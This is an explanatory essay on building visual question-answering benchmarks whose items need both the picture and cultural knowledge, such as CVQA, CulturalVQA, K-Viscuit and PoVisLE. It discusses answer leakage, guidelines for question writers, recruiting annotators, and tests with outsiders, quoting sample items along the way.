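# Designing visual question-answering benchmarks that need both the picture and cultural knowledge

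## What does it mean for a question to need both the picture and cultural knowledge?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about a picture. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the form researchers still use, in which a system receives a photograph and a question and both the question and the answer are in everyday language. Today's systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

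Some visual question-answering benchmarks cover the food, festivals, buildings and habits of particular countries. They are meant to test whether a model that learned mostly from English text and Western pictures can understand a Korean board game or a Polish street scene. Their questions therefore need to depend on both what the picture shows and what people in the country know about it. Questions without pictures would test only cultural knowledge, and a model could answer questions about colours and numbers from the picture alone.

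Each item in such a benchmark has one picture, one question, an accepted answer and any answer options. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list, usually of one right option and three wrong ones, called distractors. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option items right, and models also tend to favour certain positions in the list, so some authors use circular evaluation. They ask each item once per rotation of its options and count it correct only if every answer is right, which cuts a random guesser's expected score on four options to 1 in 256. In an open-ended item, the model writes its own answer, which must then be compared with the reference answers. A simple program can compare the strings, but many authors prefer a model judge, a language model that decides whether, for example, "at Christmas" matches "the Christmas season". Yes/no items are the simplest to score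 but also the easiest to guess.

### One picture, four questions

Suppose a photograph shows three pieces of puto bumbong, a purple rice cake from the Philippines. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about this cake among its examples for question writers. That question is in the last row below, and the other rows are variations on it.

| Question | Answer | Needs the picture? | Needs cultural knowledge? |
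|---|---|---|---|
| From which grain do cooks make this rice cake? | Rice | No | No |
| How many pieces of cake are there? | Three | Yes | No |
| When do people in the Philippines usually sell puto bumbong? | Christmas season | No | Yes |
| When is this food usually sold in the Philippines? | Christmas season | Yes | Yes |

The question about the grain contains its own answer. Anyone who can count can say how many pieces there are. If the question names the cake, a well-informed person can answer it without the picture. Only the question about "this food" meets the joint requirement, which is that answering an item takes both the picture and the cultural knowledge. One has to recognise the cake before recalling when Filipinos sell it.

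The line between seeing and knowing is partly a matter of convention. One usable test is whether an outsider, someone who neither grew up in the culture nor has long lived in it, could report the detail from the photograph. An outsider can see a purple cake in three pieces. The cake's name and season are cultural knowledge, which is widely shared within a group and much less common outside it. By this test, a naming question such as "What is the name of this rice cake?" can also need both the picture and cultural knowledge, although it requires less than the question about the season.

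Even the question in the last row is open to guessing. Romero and colleagues offer four options: the Christmas season, Independence Day, Labor Day and National Heroes Day. A person with no picture and no knowledge of Philippine food might well pick Christmas, because special foods go with Christmas in many countries. This is answer leakage, which means that someone can find the answer without the visual understanding or the cultural knowledge that the item is meant to test.

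Because of leakage, items in practice meet the joint requirement to varying degrees, and benchmark designers have to measure how far theirs do. In a text-only test, they run a model with the picture removed or replaced by noise. In a question-free test, they give the model the picture and any answer options but no question. In an outsider test, they give the items to people who can see the picture but do not know the culture. The need for cultural knowledge is harder to check than the need for the picture, because a researcher can delete a picture from a model's input but cannot cleanly delete knowledge of Philippine food from a trained model. Evidence that an item needs cultural knowledge therefore has to come largely from people who lack that knowledge.

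### From guessing to outside knowledge

Early VQA models did well because the answers in the 2015 data set, which held about 250,000 pictures and 760,000 questions, were easy to predict from the wording of the questions, without the picture. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", a program that always replied "yes" scored 87%. Part of the cause was that people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower unless they can see one.

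VQA v2, the second version of the data set, was designed to fix this problem. For each question, Goyal and colleagues showed a worker 24 pictures similar to the original and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture. A model that uses only the question gives the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one wrong.

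The reasoning behind the pairs applies to every later benchmark. To make guessing harder, a benchmark has to even out P(A|Q), the distribution of answers (A) once the question (Q) is known. If only P(A), the overall distribution of answers, is even, a guesser can still use the wording of the question. For example, 98% of the questions that opened with "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes". In VQA v2, the entropy of the answers within question types, a standard measure of unpredictability, rose by 56%.

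Pairing each question with a second picture reduced guessing but did not eliminate it. A language-only model trained on the old data fell from 48% on the old test to 41% on the new one, and the best model given the pictures fell from 60% to 54%. After training on the full balanced set, the language-only model still reached 43%. Workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. They usually failed, for example, when asked for a banana that was not yellow.

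VQA v2 made the picture matter, but answering its questions took little outside knowledge. In *OK-VQA*, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) examined 10,000 questions from the original data set for which workers had estimated the age needed to answer. By those estimates, a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of them. Marino and colleagues therefore asked workers for questions that required outside knowledge, and kept 14,055 of the 86,700 they received. They also limited how often the same answer could recur, after noticing that workers often asked "What season is it?" about pictures with snow. On the finished set, a model given only the questions scored 15%, and MUTAN, a strong VQA model of the time, scored 26%.

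OK-VQA's opening example pairs a picture of a teddy bear with the question "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" The answer is Teddy Roosevelt. The question requires outside knowledge but not the picture, because a person who knows the story can answer from the words "American president" and "stuffed animal" alone. OK-VQA also doesn't account for the fact that the story is American lore. Classifying it as general knowledge involves an unstated choice about whose knowledge counts as general.

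### Pictures from several cultures

Two 2021 benchmarks addressed that problem through their choice of pictures. *Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced GD-VCR (Geo-Diverse Visual Commonsense Reasoning), a set of 328 stills, mainly from Western, East Asian, South Asian and African films and television series. People familiar with each region wrote 886 questions about them. A typical question asks what two people in the still are taking part in. The answer is a wedding, whether the bride wears white or wears red with a cloth over her face. Two models trained on mostly Western film scenes scored 64% and 67% on the Western stills but only 46% and 50% on the East Asian ones. The gaps between regions were narrower on a small additional set of plain recognition questions, so at least part of the models' difficulty was in interpreting what they had recognised.

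Yin and colleagues also gave 40 questions per region to workers in the United Kingdom and the United States, who scored 89% overall. They scored lowest on the East Asian stills, at 83%, and slightly higher on the South Asian stills (93%) than on the Western ones (91%), though with so few questions the small differences mean little. Yin and colleagues take the high overall score as evidence that people carry their common sense over to unfamiliar settings far better than models do. It is equally evidence that most of the questions did not need an insider. Someone who has never been to a Chinese wedding can often recognize one from the clothes and the crowd. Writers were also told to put answers in common English expressions and to avoid names specific to a region, which further reduced the need for insider knowledge.

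Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, started at an earlier step, the choice of what the pictures show. Many picture collections take their list of subjects from ImageNet, which drew on an English lexical database. For MaRVL (Multicultural Reasoning over Vision and Language), native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose both the concepts and the pictures. About a fifth of the concepts, including Turkish oil wrestling and the South Indian dosa, had no entry in that English database. Each of the 5,670 items consists of two pictures and a statement that is true or false of them. Native speakers averaged 96%, while models that had learned the task in English averaged 54% to 56% in the new languages, barely better than chance. The models scored about 73% on the English equivalent.

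Language explains only some of that gap. When Liu and colleagues had the Mandarin statements translated into English by hand, the models still scored roughly ten points lower than on the English benchmark, which suggests that the unfamiliar subjects also lowered their scores. But a statement can involve an unfamiliar subject without requiring cultural knowledge. One of the Tamil statements says that more than two players in yellow shirts are taming a bull. The scene is jallikattu, a bull-taming event that is part of an Indian festivity, but judging the statement requires counting shirts. Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, where they argue that MaRVL mainly tests counting and spatial reasoning on culturally varied pictures and leaves cultural common sense untested.

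### Four benchmarks that ask for both

The benchmarks released since 2024 are designed to have cultural questions as well as cultural pictures. Four of them differ enough in size, format and authorship to show most of the choices a designer can make.

CVQA is the broadest. Its core team works at MBZUAI, a university for artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and recruited speakers through language communities around the world. Contributors of at least 100 validated questions could become co-authors. Every question exists in English and in a local language. The data set is divided by country and language, so Mexican Spanish and Spanish from Spain form separate parts, as do Indonesian and Javanese within Indonesia. Seven of its ten subject categories come directly from OK-VQA. Romero and colleagues split OK-VQA's combined category for geography, history, language and culture into two, and added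 one for public figures and pop culture.

CulturalVQA, by Awal and colleagues, is a smaller benchmark with open-ended questions about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions. Each question has one to five answers from people within the culture, and GPT-4 judges the models' answers. About 44% of the questions deal with rituals and traditions, which Awal and colleagues regard as the intangible side of culture and as neglected elsewhere.

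*Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2024) presents K-Viscuit, a benchmark that covers only South Korea. GPT-4-Turbo drafted most of the questions, and native speakers selected and corrected them. Each picture has one question that requires the model to recognise something (237 in all) and at least one that requires it to apply cultural knowledge (420 in all).

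The newest of the four is PoVisLE, the Polish Vision-Language Evaluation. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues developed it at NASK, a national research institute in Warsaw, and wrote every question by hand in Polish (*Jako Tako or Fluent?*, 2026). Every question is tied to a picture, and the benchmark tests Polish culture as well as the language, including idioms, spelling and dialect. Kołos and colleagues class 168 questions, about 7% of the total, as general image understanding or visual reasoning, and say that these do not always require cultural knowledge.

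| Benchmark | Authors | Questions | Pictures | Countries | Language of the questions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | Romero and colleagues | 10,374 | 5,239 | 30 | 31 languages, each with English | Multiple choice, four options |
| CulturalVQA | Awal and colleagues | 2,378 | 2,328 | 11 | English | Open-ended |
| K-Viscuit | Park and colleagues | 657 | 237 | 1 (South Korea) | English | Multiple choice, four options |
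| PoVisLE | Kołos and colleagues | 2,366 | 1,117 | 1 (Poland) | Polish | 868 yes/no, 855 multiple choice, 643 open-ended |

### What counts as cultural, and for whom

A designer who wants questions to need cultural knowledge has to say what counts as cultural knowledge. None of these teams claims to have defined culture, and they use stand-ins instead. Romero and colleagues rely on common-ground knowledge, which is what people in a region generally share about topics such as local dishes, history and places. Awal and colleagues treat a country as a proxy for a cultural group and look for concepts that its members recognise, such as the Persian bread lavash, and common sense that they share, such as the German expectation that people will waltz at a wedding. Park and colleagues start from things that Koreans meet in daily life, grouped under ten headings from food to agriculture.

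The Polish team gives the most explicit rule. For Kołos and colleagues, a concept is culturally relevant if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- people widely recognise it within Poland, either nationally or within a particular region or subgroup;
- primary or secondary schools teach it;
- it appears in shared media discourse;
- a viewer needs it to interpret a culturally grounded scene.

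Highly specialised knowledge, such as the concepts of a university discipline, does not count. The conditions about schools and media are useful because a second person can check them against a curriculum or a newspaper archive. The condition about culturally grounded scenes is less useful because it defines "cultural" in terms of what is "culturally grounded".

All four teams define the group by national borders, at least as a first approximation, which works better for some countries than for others. Awal and colleagues compared insiders' answers with those of other insiders from the same country. The answers matched more than 80% of the time in Iran, 62% in Nigeria and 56% in Rwanda. They attribute the low figures partly to diversity within those countries, where the same object can mean different things to different communities. Romero and colleagues concede that common knowledge may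 vary from city to city and with age. The Polish rule allows for regional variation by admitting knowledge found only in one region. But a lifelong resident of Warsaw may not understand a dialect word from another part of the country, so the relevant insider for that item is someone from the region rather than just any Pole.

These working definitions use "specialised cultural knowledge" in an unusual sense. Knowledge of protein folding is specialised because few people anywhere have studied it, whereas knowledge of when the purple rice cakes go on sale is specialised only for people outside the culture. A ten-year-old in Manila may have it when a professor of food chemistry in Oslo may not. The age estimates that Marino and colleagues used to show that older questions were too easy would therefore mislead here, because a question can be easy for insiders and still test cultural knowledge.

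A question can be too hard to test cultural knowledge. Suppose an item asked for the year of the first printed recipe for puto bumbong. Hardly any model would get it right, but hardly any Filipino would either, so a low score would reflect the difficulty of archival research rather than a lack of knowledge about Philippine culture. Counting the pieces of cake is too easy for outsiders, who do as well on it as insiders. Awal and colleagues therefore asked question writers to aim for questions that people from their own culture would find easy and outsiders would find difficult.

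## How do guidelines make a question depend on the picture?

People who know a culture well tend to name things in the questions they write. If a question names a festival, for example, anyone who has heard of the festival can answer without the picture. Benchmark designers therefore teach question writers to replace the name with words that point to the picture.

### Replacing the name with a pointer

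Romero and colleagues explain the technique in their guidelines for CVQA with the Mama Negra, a festival in Ecuador. They accept the question "In which month is this celebration held?" They reject the same question with the festival's name in it, because a person can answer that version without looking at the picture. A writer can reach the accepted version in four steps:

1. Choose a cultural entity that a photograph can show, such as the Mama Negra.
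2. Choose a fact about it that the photograph does not show, such as the month.
3. Write the question in the ordinary way, with the name.
4. Replace the name with a pointer, which is usually "this" and a general noun, as in "this celebration".

When the question uses the pointer, a person has to recognise the festival before recalling its month, as with the rice cakes. Even someone who knows the date of every festival in Ecuador cannot answer without using the picture to identify the festival.

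Writers have to choose the general noun with some care, because a more specific noun makes the question clearer but makes the answer easier to guess without the picture. Romero and colleagues also tell writers to avoid questions as vague as "What is this?" and to prefer "What is the name of this vehicle?" For the picture of puto bumbong, CVQA's example questions use "this rice cake" to ask for the name and the broader "this food" to ask about the season.

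The replacement is simple enough to automate. *Select, Substitute, Search* (2021) describes a data set called S3VQA, which its authors built from Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each object name, they found a more general label, such as "bird" for "peacock". A language model wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia text about the object, and the authors kept only the questions that contained the object's name. They then replaced the name with "this" and the general label, so "What does a peacock eat?" would become "What does this bird eat?" After cleaning up the questions manually, they added a photograph of the object. Such questions need the picture only to identify the object whose name was removed.

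A question can give away what is in the picture without naming it. "Why does this bird have eyespots on its tail?" describes a peacock about as clearly as the word "peacock" does. Writers can check for this by considering which entities the wording could refer to. Someone who knows the culture but cannot see the picture does best by giving the answer that fits the most of these entities. If all of them are equally likely to be in the picture, the chance of being right is the share that have that answer. A question that asks for the month of the Mama Negra can refer to only one celebration, so the chance is 100%. If it says "this celebration" instead, it could refer to any celebration in Ecuador, and those fall in many different months. In practice, writers favour famous things, so a guesser who does the same will beat this estimate.

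### What the instructions require

The instructions for CVQA, CulturalVQA and PoVisLE all require questions that cannot be answered without the picture, but they differ in how much help they give the writer.

| | CVQA | CulturalVQA | PoVisLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for the picture | "answerable only by looking at the image" | "must not be answerable without looking at the image" | Answer not obtainable "from textual knowledge alone" |
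| Words for what the picture shows | Taught through the Mama Negra example | No separate rule in the written instructions, which come with a video and examples | Neutral references such as "the man in the picture" |
| Simple naming questions | Allowed, though harder ones are welcome | No rule | Multi-step questions preferred wherever possible |
| Questions per picture | 1 to 3 | Usually 1 | 1 to 10 |

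Kołos and colleagues tell question writers to use neutral references, preferring "the man in the picture" to "the famous musician in the picture". Suppose a Polish benchmark asked which instrument the famous musician in the picture played. Many Poles would think of Chopin and answer "the piano" without looking at the picture, because "famous musician" narrows the candidates to the best-known people in one profession.

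Changing the reference to "the man in the picture" would fix only part of this question, because asking about an instrument implies that the man is a musician. The fact a writer chooses to ask about can reveal as much as the words that refer to the picture. Kołos and colleagues include an example, for a different purpose, in their instructions to a model judge: a question about which dynasty the king on a banknote belonged to, with the answer "the Jagiellonians". Poland's ordinary banknotes now show six rulers: three Piasts, two Jagiellonians and John III Sobieski. A Pole who always answered "Piast" without seeing the note would be right for half of them. A question about the ruler's father would have been harder to guess, since all six had different fathers.

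CVQA's sentence "The question must be answerable only by looking at the image" could mean that looking is necessary, so nobody can answer without the picture, or that looking is sufficient, so the picture alone gives the answer. A reviewer who took the second reading would accept a question about the number of rice cakes and reject the one about the season in which Filipinos sell them. That would exclude the cultural knowledge that the benchmark exists to test. The Mama Negra example shows that Romero and colleagues meant that looking is necessary.

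Other teams have inherited or repeated the ambiguity. Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, followed CVQA's guidelines to build a benchmark of about 7,500 question-answer pairs for 15 African languages. They gave CVQA's sentence to their writers unchanged, but their checklist for reviewers requires a question to be "answerable from the image alone". They probably meant "without the answer options", because they suggest covering the options to see whether the question still works. Taken literally, though, the phrase describes a question that needs no cultural knowledge, and another line of the same checklist requires questions to need it.

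Kołos and colleagues ask their validators to confirm that a question's answer can be derived "solely from the visual content" and that nobody can answer it without the picture. Taken literally, the first condition would rule out one of their own model questions, "Which sport is this man's wife known for?", since an ordinary photograph of a man does not show his wife's sport. Awal and colleagues avoid this problem in CulturalVQA by listing two numbered requirements, that answering the question must require looking at the picture and that it must require understanding the culture.

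### Questions with several steps

Kołos and colleagues break the question about the man's wife into three steps: recognising the man, working out who his wife is, and recalling her sport. A naming question needs only the first step, so it tests whether someone can name the person or building in the picture, but not what else they know about that person or building.

Extra steps do not necessarily make the picture more important. In the question about the wife, the picture is useful only for identifying the man, and the rest is recall. One CVQA question needs the picture twice. It asks for the colour of the T-shirt worn by the youngest member of "this group". One has to recognise the group from the picture, know which member is the youngest, and then find that person in the picture to see the colour. Someone with only the text would have to guess, however much they knew about the group.

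Tonja and colleagues give their writers patterns for questions that depend on the picture. One pattern asks for an extreme, as in "Who was the youngest among them?", where the answer is Cyril Ramaphosa. Another links two facts, as in a question about the brand whose chief executive is in the picture. A third asks which national dish is often made from the ingredients in the picture. Tonja and colleagues also tell writers to avoid plain identity questions such as "What is this?", which CVQA's guidelines allow.

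Romero and colleagues found that, under CVQA's more permissive rule, writers in some regions were more likely to produce simple "what is" questions, while others asked for deeper cultural knowledge. They warn that comparisons between countries may therefore be unfair.

Longer questions can also contain more clues. A guesser can learn from the question about the wife that the man is married to someone known in sport. Few Polish couples fit that description, and a guesser who cannot think of any can still try a popular sport such as tennis.

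### Clues that remain in the wording

Awal and colleagues tell writers that they will reject work that breaks the rules, yet several of their own sample items contain strong clues.

| Question in CulturalVQA | Accepted answer | What the wording gives away |
|---|---|---|
| "What are women obligated to wear?" | Hijab, headscarf | Nearly everything, since nothing in it refers to the picture |
| A question asking for the name of "the Brazilian style of serving beef" in the picture | Rodízio de carne | The country, the food and the kind of custom |
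| "what do the feather on his head mean?" | Chief | The most telling detail in the picture |
| "What is the name of this famous Hindu temple shown above?" | Janaki temple | The religion, and that the temple is well known |
| "At which famous event is this dish often served?" | Oktoberfest | That the event is well known and involves food |
| "Which city is the origin of the dish shown in the image?" | Suzhou | Only that the answer is a city |

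The question about women doesn't refer to the picture. It doesn't say which women or which country it means, but the words "women" and "obligated" are enough to answer it, because compulsory clothing for women quickly brings the headscarf to mind. The question about the feather does refer to the picture, through the word "his", but the writer has also described the one detail a viewer would need to notice, so someone who has read about feathered headdresses can answer without seeing the man.

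Describing a custom can reveal as much about a picture as naming the object in it. One item asks on what occasion a woman puts salt in the hot drink in the picture, and the accepted answer is "Ask for blessing". The question doesn't name the drink, but even without the picture, many Turks would recognise the tradition in which a prospective bride serves salted coffee when a suitor's family visits.

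Several of the samples name the country. One asks what instrument a lady is using to prepare Ethiopian coffee, and the answer, "jebena", is the name of the Ethiopian coffee pot. Another asks what type of glass Turkish people use for "the thing depicted in the image". This wording avoids the word "tea", but "Turkish people" and "glass" leave few other drinks to consider. GPT-4 still missed the accepted answer, "Slim-waisted glass", even with the picture, so a clue that helps a knowledgeable person may not make the question easy for a model.

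Romero and colleagues' examples of acceptable questions also contain place names. One asks for the name of "this monument located in Quito", and the answer is the Virgin of El Panecillo, a statue that overlooks the city. Someone guessing without the picture who knows Quito would probably try it first. The question about when Filipinos sell puto bumbong names the Philippines, but there the name is useful, because a food can go on sale at different times in different places and the writer has to make clear whose custom the question is about. The writer can leave the name out when the picture already makes the place obvious.

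Naming the country seems to help a model more when it doesn't have the picture. When Awal and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the text of the questions, its score rose once they added the country. Romero and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the pictures included and found little effect. When the prompt named the country, LLaVA-1.5, an open model, went from 48.3% to 49.6% on the English questions, while CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, fell from 43.8% to 42.7%. A plausible explanation is that the country's name mostly repeats what the picture already shows.

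Researchers can also put the clue back when they run the test. For their main results, Tonja and colleagues told each model which country the question was relevant to, because the models did better with that information. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 79% on the English questions with or without the country. On the multiple-choice questions in African languages, adding the country raised its average from 73% to 76%, with most of the gain coming from Zulu (40% to 62%) and Sesotho (48% to 65%).

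The language of the question is a further clue, and no rewording can remove it. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine in the local languages. The answer to one Czech question, about the name of "the singer in the picture", is Karel Kryl. The wording gives his profession, and the language suggests that he is Czech. A Slovak question, "Which Slovak cave is in the picture?", also states the country, so a guesser can choose from a short list of well-known caves. The Ukrainian question "Who is shown in the photo?" reveals much less, although its language still suggests a Ukrainian. PoVisLE has the same limitation because all its questions are in Polish.

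### Recruiting and checking the writers

Someone who has just looked at the picture and knows the answer has trouble noticing such clues. Awal and colleagues found that written rules took a long time to get right. They began on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and ran pilot rounds in India. They debated and refined the guidelines for about a month and consider that time well spent.

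When Awal and colleagues tried to expand beyond the United States, Canada, India and Brazil, they found almost no active Mechanical Turk workers willing to annotate in the eight other countries they tried, including Japan, Germany, Iran, China and Morocco. They turned instead to two research communities: Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Masakhane, an organisation for research on African languages. This let them include Germany, Iran and China.

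The change also improved supervision. Awal and colleagues held workshops for the community annotators and answered their questions in long email threads, but had struggled to give timely feedback to people on Mechanical Turk. They discarded a significant amount of the Mechanical Turk data because the writers had not followed the guidelines. They do not say how much they discarded or which rules the writers broke most often, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem involved the rules about the picture.

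Romero and colleagues recruited through communities from the start. Their 76 annotators worked in teams of up to three for each country-language pair. The organisers spot-checked the work as it came in and told writers when their items broke the guidelines. A second annotator from the same team then reviewed every item and could edit, comment on or approve it.

Romero and colleagues used the spot checks to compile a list of common mistakes for these reviewers: typing and grammar errors, questions with no cultural content, questions that people could answer without the picture, and pictures from unsuitable sources. The writers' guidelines included the Mama Negra example, but it was evidently not enough to prevent the mistake it illustrated. The reviewers were close colleagues of the writers, and co-authorship depended on the number of validated questions, so some reviewers may have been lenient.

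Tonja and colleagues screened the freelancers they paid to write items. Each candidate received training and wrote 50 items, and only those who met the standard and acted on the feedback wrote the remaining 450 for their language. An experienced native speaker, called a language coordinator, reviewed every submission and discussed problems with the writer. The project team settled the remaining disagreements and made a final check.

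Questions about pictures seem to be harder to write than questions without them. For CUS-QA, Libovický and colleagues discarded about 34% of the questions about pictures (568 of 1,665) but only 16% of the text questions (527 of 3,334), judging by their counts before and after a manual check. For the Ukrainian questions about pictures, the share was 46%. They rejected a question if its fact was known worldwide, too obscure or wrong, or if its phrasing was unclear. None of these criteria concerns whether a person needs the picture, so the remaining questions could still contain clues such as "Slovak cave".

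PoVisLE had the smallest core team. Two annotators with a background in linguistics did most of the work, after training with worked examples. A different annotator reviewed each item, partly to check whether people could answer it without the picture. A more senior colleague, the super-annotator, read samples to find recurring faults and had to approve any deletion or complete replacement. Such a small team can keep its standards consistent, but its questions reflect fewer people's habits and interests. Kołos and colleagues partly offset this with auxiliary annotators from many regions of Poland.

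Human reviewers may miss questions that can be answered without the picture, because they normally see the picture and the question together, as CVQA's did. Once they have seen the picture, they can only imagine how the question would look to someone who had not, and adding more reviewers will not necessarily fix this. The people who wrote additional answers for CulturalVQA also had the picture in front of them, so their answers could show whether cultural insiders agreed but not whether they had needed to look. One remedy is to show reviewers the question first and reveal the picture only after they have tried to answer. Kołos and colleagues used models instead. During annotation, they regularly tested models on the questions without the pictures and had the annotators rewrite or remove those the models answered correctly.

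## How do authors make sure that seeing the picture is not enough?

Some questions, like the one about the number of rice cakes, depend on the picture but need no cultural knowledge. Authors therefore need a separate rule to make sure that a question requires this knowledge, and they usually define the rule by who should be able to answer.

### Easy for insiders, hard for outsiders

CulturalVQA has the clearest written rule, which is that questions should be easy for insiders to answer and impossible for people unfamiliar with the culture. Awal and colleagues also checked that annotators were insiders for each picture they wrote about. Annotators had to be natives of the country or to have lived there for at least 18 months, and before writing they stated how familiar they were with the cultural concept in the picture. Those who did not know the concept could open a box of background information,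 but Awal and colleagues asked them to do so only when absolutely necessary. An annotator who has just learned a fact from the box doesn't know whether other people in the country know it. Annotators could also skip pictures that were unfamiliar or culturally irrelevant, and they skipped about 20% of all the pictures they saw.

Predicting what outsiders know is harder. One CulturalVQA item asks in which holiday season the things in the picture are popular (Christmas), and another shows a flag and asks for the related national anthem ("Oh Canada"). Insiders find these easy, but so do many people elsewhere. Kołos and colleagues admit a similar risk in their own benchmark, where annotators may treat something as specific to their culture when several regions share it. A Pole might write a question about filled dumplings without thinking of the Ukrainians who eat nearly the same dish, and the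 question would then be easier for someone from Lviv than for someone from Lima.

Asking what an object means is probably a safer way to require cultural knowledge than asking what it is. In workshops described in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), participants said that foreigners would struggle with the connotations of particular jewellery, clothing, food and religious festivals. An outsider can see a necklace in a photograph without knowing that it marks the wearer as married.

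Authors can also ask people who know both cultures. In *Jury Duty* (2026), five American and five mainland Chinese annotators, all fluent in both cultures, rated how likely someone from the other culture was to understand the reasoning behind an answer. The paper uses these ratings as a rough measure of how far a cultural reference has spread. Benchmark authors could use the same scale to flag items like the one about Christmas. But the ratings are predictions, and they are about understanding an answer, which is easier than coming up with it.

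### Recognising a thing and knowing about it

Park and colleagues divide K-Viscuit's questions into two types. Type 1 questions test recognition by asking for the name of the main object or activity in the picture. Type 2 questions require applying cultural knowledge, and can also require reasoning or several steps. One Type 2 question concerns Cheomseongdae, an ancient stone observatory in Gyeongju. Answering it requires recognising the building and working out that it served a similar purpose to the Griffith Observatory in Los Angeles.

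Park and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo draft the Type 2 questions. Their prompt required questions that left out the object's name, depended on both the picture and some knowledge of Korean culture, and didn't ask the reader to recognise or count objects. It also recommended questions that foreigners would find difficult. Native speakers then reviewed the drafts and removed those that mainly tested recognition.

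The sample questions in that prompt are less strict than its rules. One describes a multicoloured roof decoration and asks what kind it is, so it is a naming question like those of Type 1. Another asks how tourists usually get up a mountain with a tower on it. The answer is a cable car, which a foreign tourist may know better than a Korean who has never made the trip. Someone who has never been to Korea might also choose the cable car over the other options, which are a bus, a bicycle and a funicular railway.

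### Items that need no cultural knowledge

CVQA has no equivalent of the Type 2 label, and several of the questions that Romero and colleagues give its writers as acceptable examples need little or no cultural knowledge.

| Approved example | Accepted answer | What a person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the material of the bowl?" (South Korea) | Stone | What stone, ceramic, glass and steel look like |
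| "What are these people doing?" (Indonesia) | Performing ablution | Some acquaintance with Muslim prayer, which is common far beyond Indonesia |
| "What is the name of the flower in this picture?" (Malaysia) | Rafflesia | Some botany |
| "In what year is this photo taken?" (Indonesia) | 2015 | The date of one event, which few Indonesians would remember |

The stone bowl shows how easily a writer can produce a question that needs only the picture. The other question about the same picture asks what cooks call this type of bowl, and few outsiders would know the answer, *dolsot*. The writer then asked what the bowl is made of, which anyone can see. A Korean could also work out the material from the name, since *dolsot* means "stone pot", but the question fails the joint requirement because cultural knowledge is helpful rather than necessary.

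Whether a question requires cultural knowledge can depend on the picture, so a reviewer has to judge the two together. Romero and colleagues cite a question about the T-shirt of the group's youngest member as one of their more complex ones. It requires outside knowledge if the picture shows a famous band whose members look about the same age, but not if it shows a family with a toddler.

Some CVQA scores may reflect questions that need little cultural knowledge. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 59% of the English questions about people and everyday life, but only 45% of those about food. Romero and colleagues suggest that this is because models are trained on a great deal of everyday human activity. Questions about what people are doing may also need less cultural knowledge than questions about what they eat.

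Kołos and colleagues label the items in PoVisLE that test perception. Of these 168 items, 118 test image understanding, which they define as direct recognition and interpretation of what is visible, and 50 test visual reasoning about relationships within the picture. The settings are still Polish, such as public spaces or signs in Polish. Every model scored highest on image understanding. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 79% on it without its reasoning mode, against 38% overall. If every item counted equally, the 118 items would raise its overall score by about two points. Readers can use the labels to exclude these items, which they can't do with CVQA because its categories are based on subject.

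One of PoVisLE's rules for reviewers could produce more items of this kind. Reviewers have to check that an interpretation is "broadly understandable". If it relies on specific local knowledge, they have to reword the question or add the missing context. The rule is probably meant to help Poles from other regions, since its example is marking a regional word as non-standard. But a reviewer who applied it strictly would remove the need for the knowledge that the item was meant to test.

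### Substitutes for removing knowledge

To check that seeing the picture is not enough, researchers can test people who lack the cultural knowledge, test models that have had little chance to acquire it, or change the culture while keeping the visual task the same. They cannot delete the knowledge from a model as they can delete a picture from a question, because what the model has learned about Korean bowls is spread through the same network that it uses to recognise bowls in general. Telling the model to answer as if it had never heard of Korea would mainly test how well it follows that instruction.

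The outsider test, which showed how few of the film-still questions needed an insider, is the most direct of these. A test on insiders alone cannot show this. The human baseline in *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026), a benchmark on World Heritage sites in China, comes from three native Chinese speakers who worked on the project. Such a baseline can show that knowledgeable people can answer the questions, but they would also score highly on questions about roof colours, which need no cultural knowledge.

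Comparing models with different exposure to a culture takes less work, and PoVisLE's results allow a rough comparison. LLaVA-Bielik-11B, a model adapted to Polish, scored 40% on culture and tradition, against 32% for InternVL3.5-38B, a general model more than three times its size. It was also two to four points ahead on art, geography and history, but slightly behind on image understanding and far behind on visual reasoning, at 22% against 39%. This is roughly what one would expect if the cultural categories depend on knowledge of Poland and the perception categories do not. A second model adapted to Polish, LLaVA-PLLuM-12B, fits the pattern less well, since it beat InternVL only on culture and tradition.

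It is hard to measure how much exposure a model has had. InternVL 1.5, an earlier model in the same family, scored 71% on CulturalVQA's questions about the United States and 27% on those about Ethiopia. The gap looks like an effect of exposure, but the questions for the two countries also differ. To measure exposure directly, Awal and colleagues searched for the benchmark's answers in 1.3 million samples from LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures used to train the model. After they adjusted for the number of answers in each category, food accounted for 47% of the matches and clothing for 6.5%. The model still did better on clothing than on food, so counting words in captions evidently does not measure what a model has learned about a subject.

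Paired items would come closest to an experiment. An author could show pictures of puto bumbong, a Filipino rice cake, and a British Christmas pudding, and ask of each, "In which season do people usually eat this?" The question and answer are the same for both, but the cultural knowledge needed is different. If a model failed only on the rice cake, the cause could not be a general inability to read the question or recall a season. The rice cake might still be harder to recognise, so the author would also need to ask the model to name the food in each picture.

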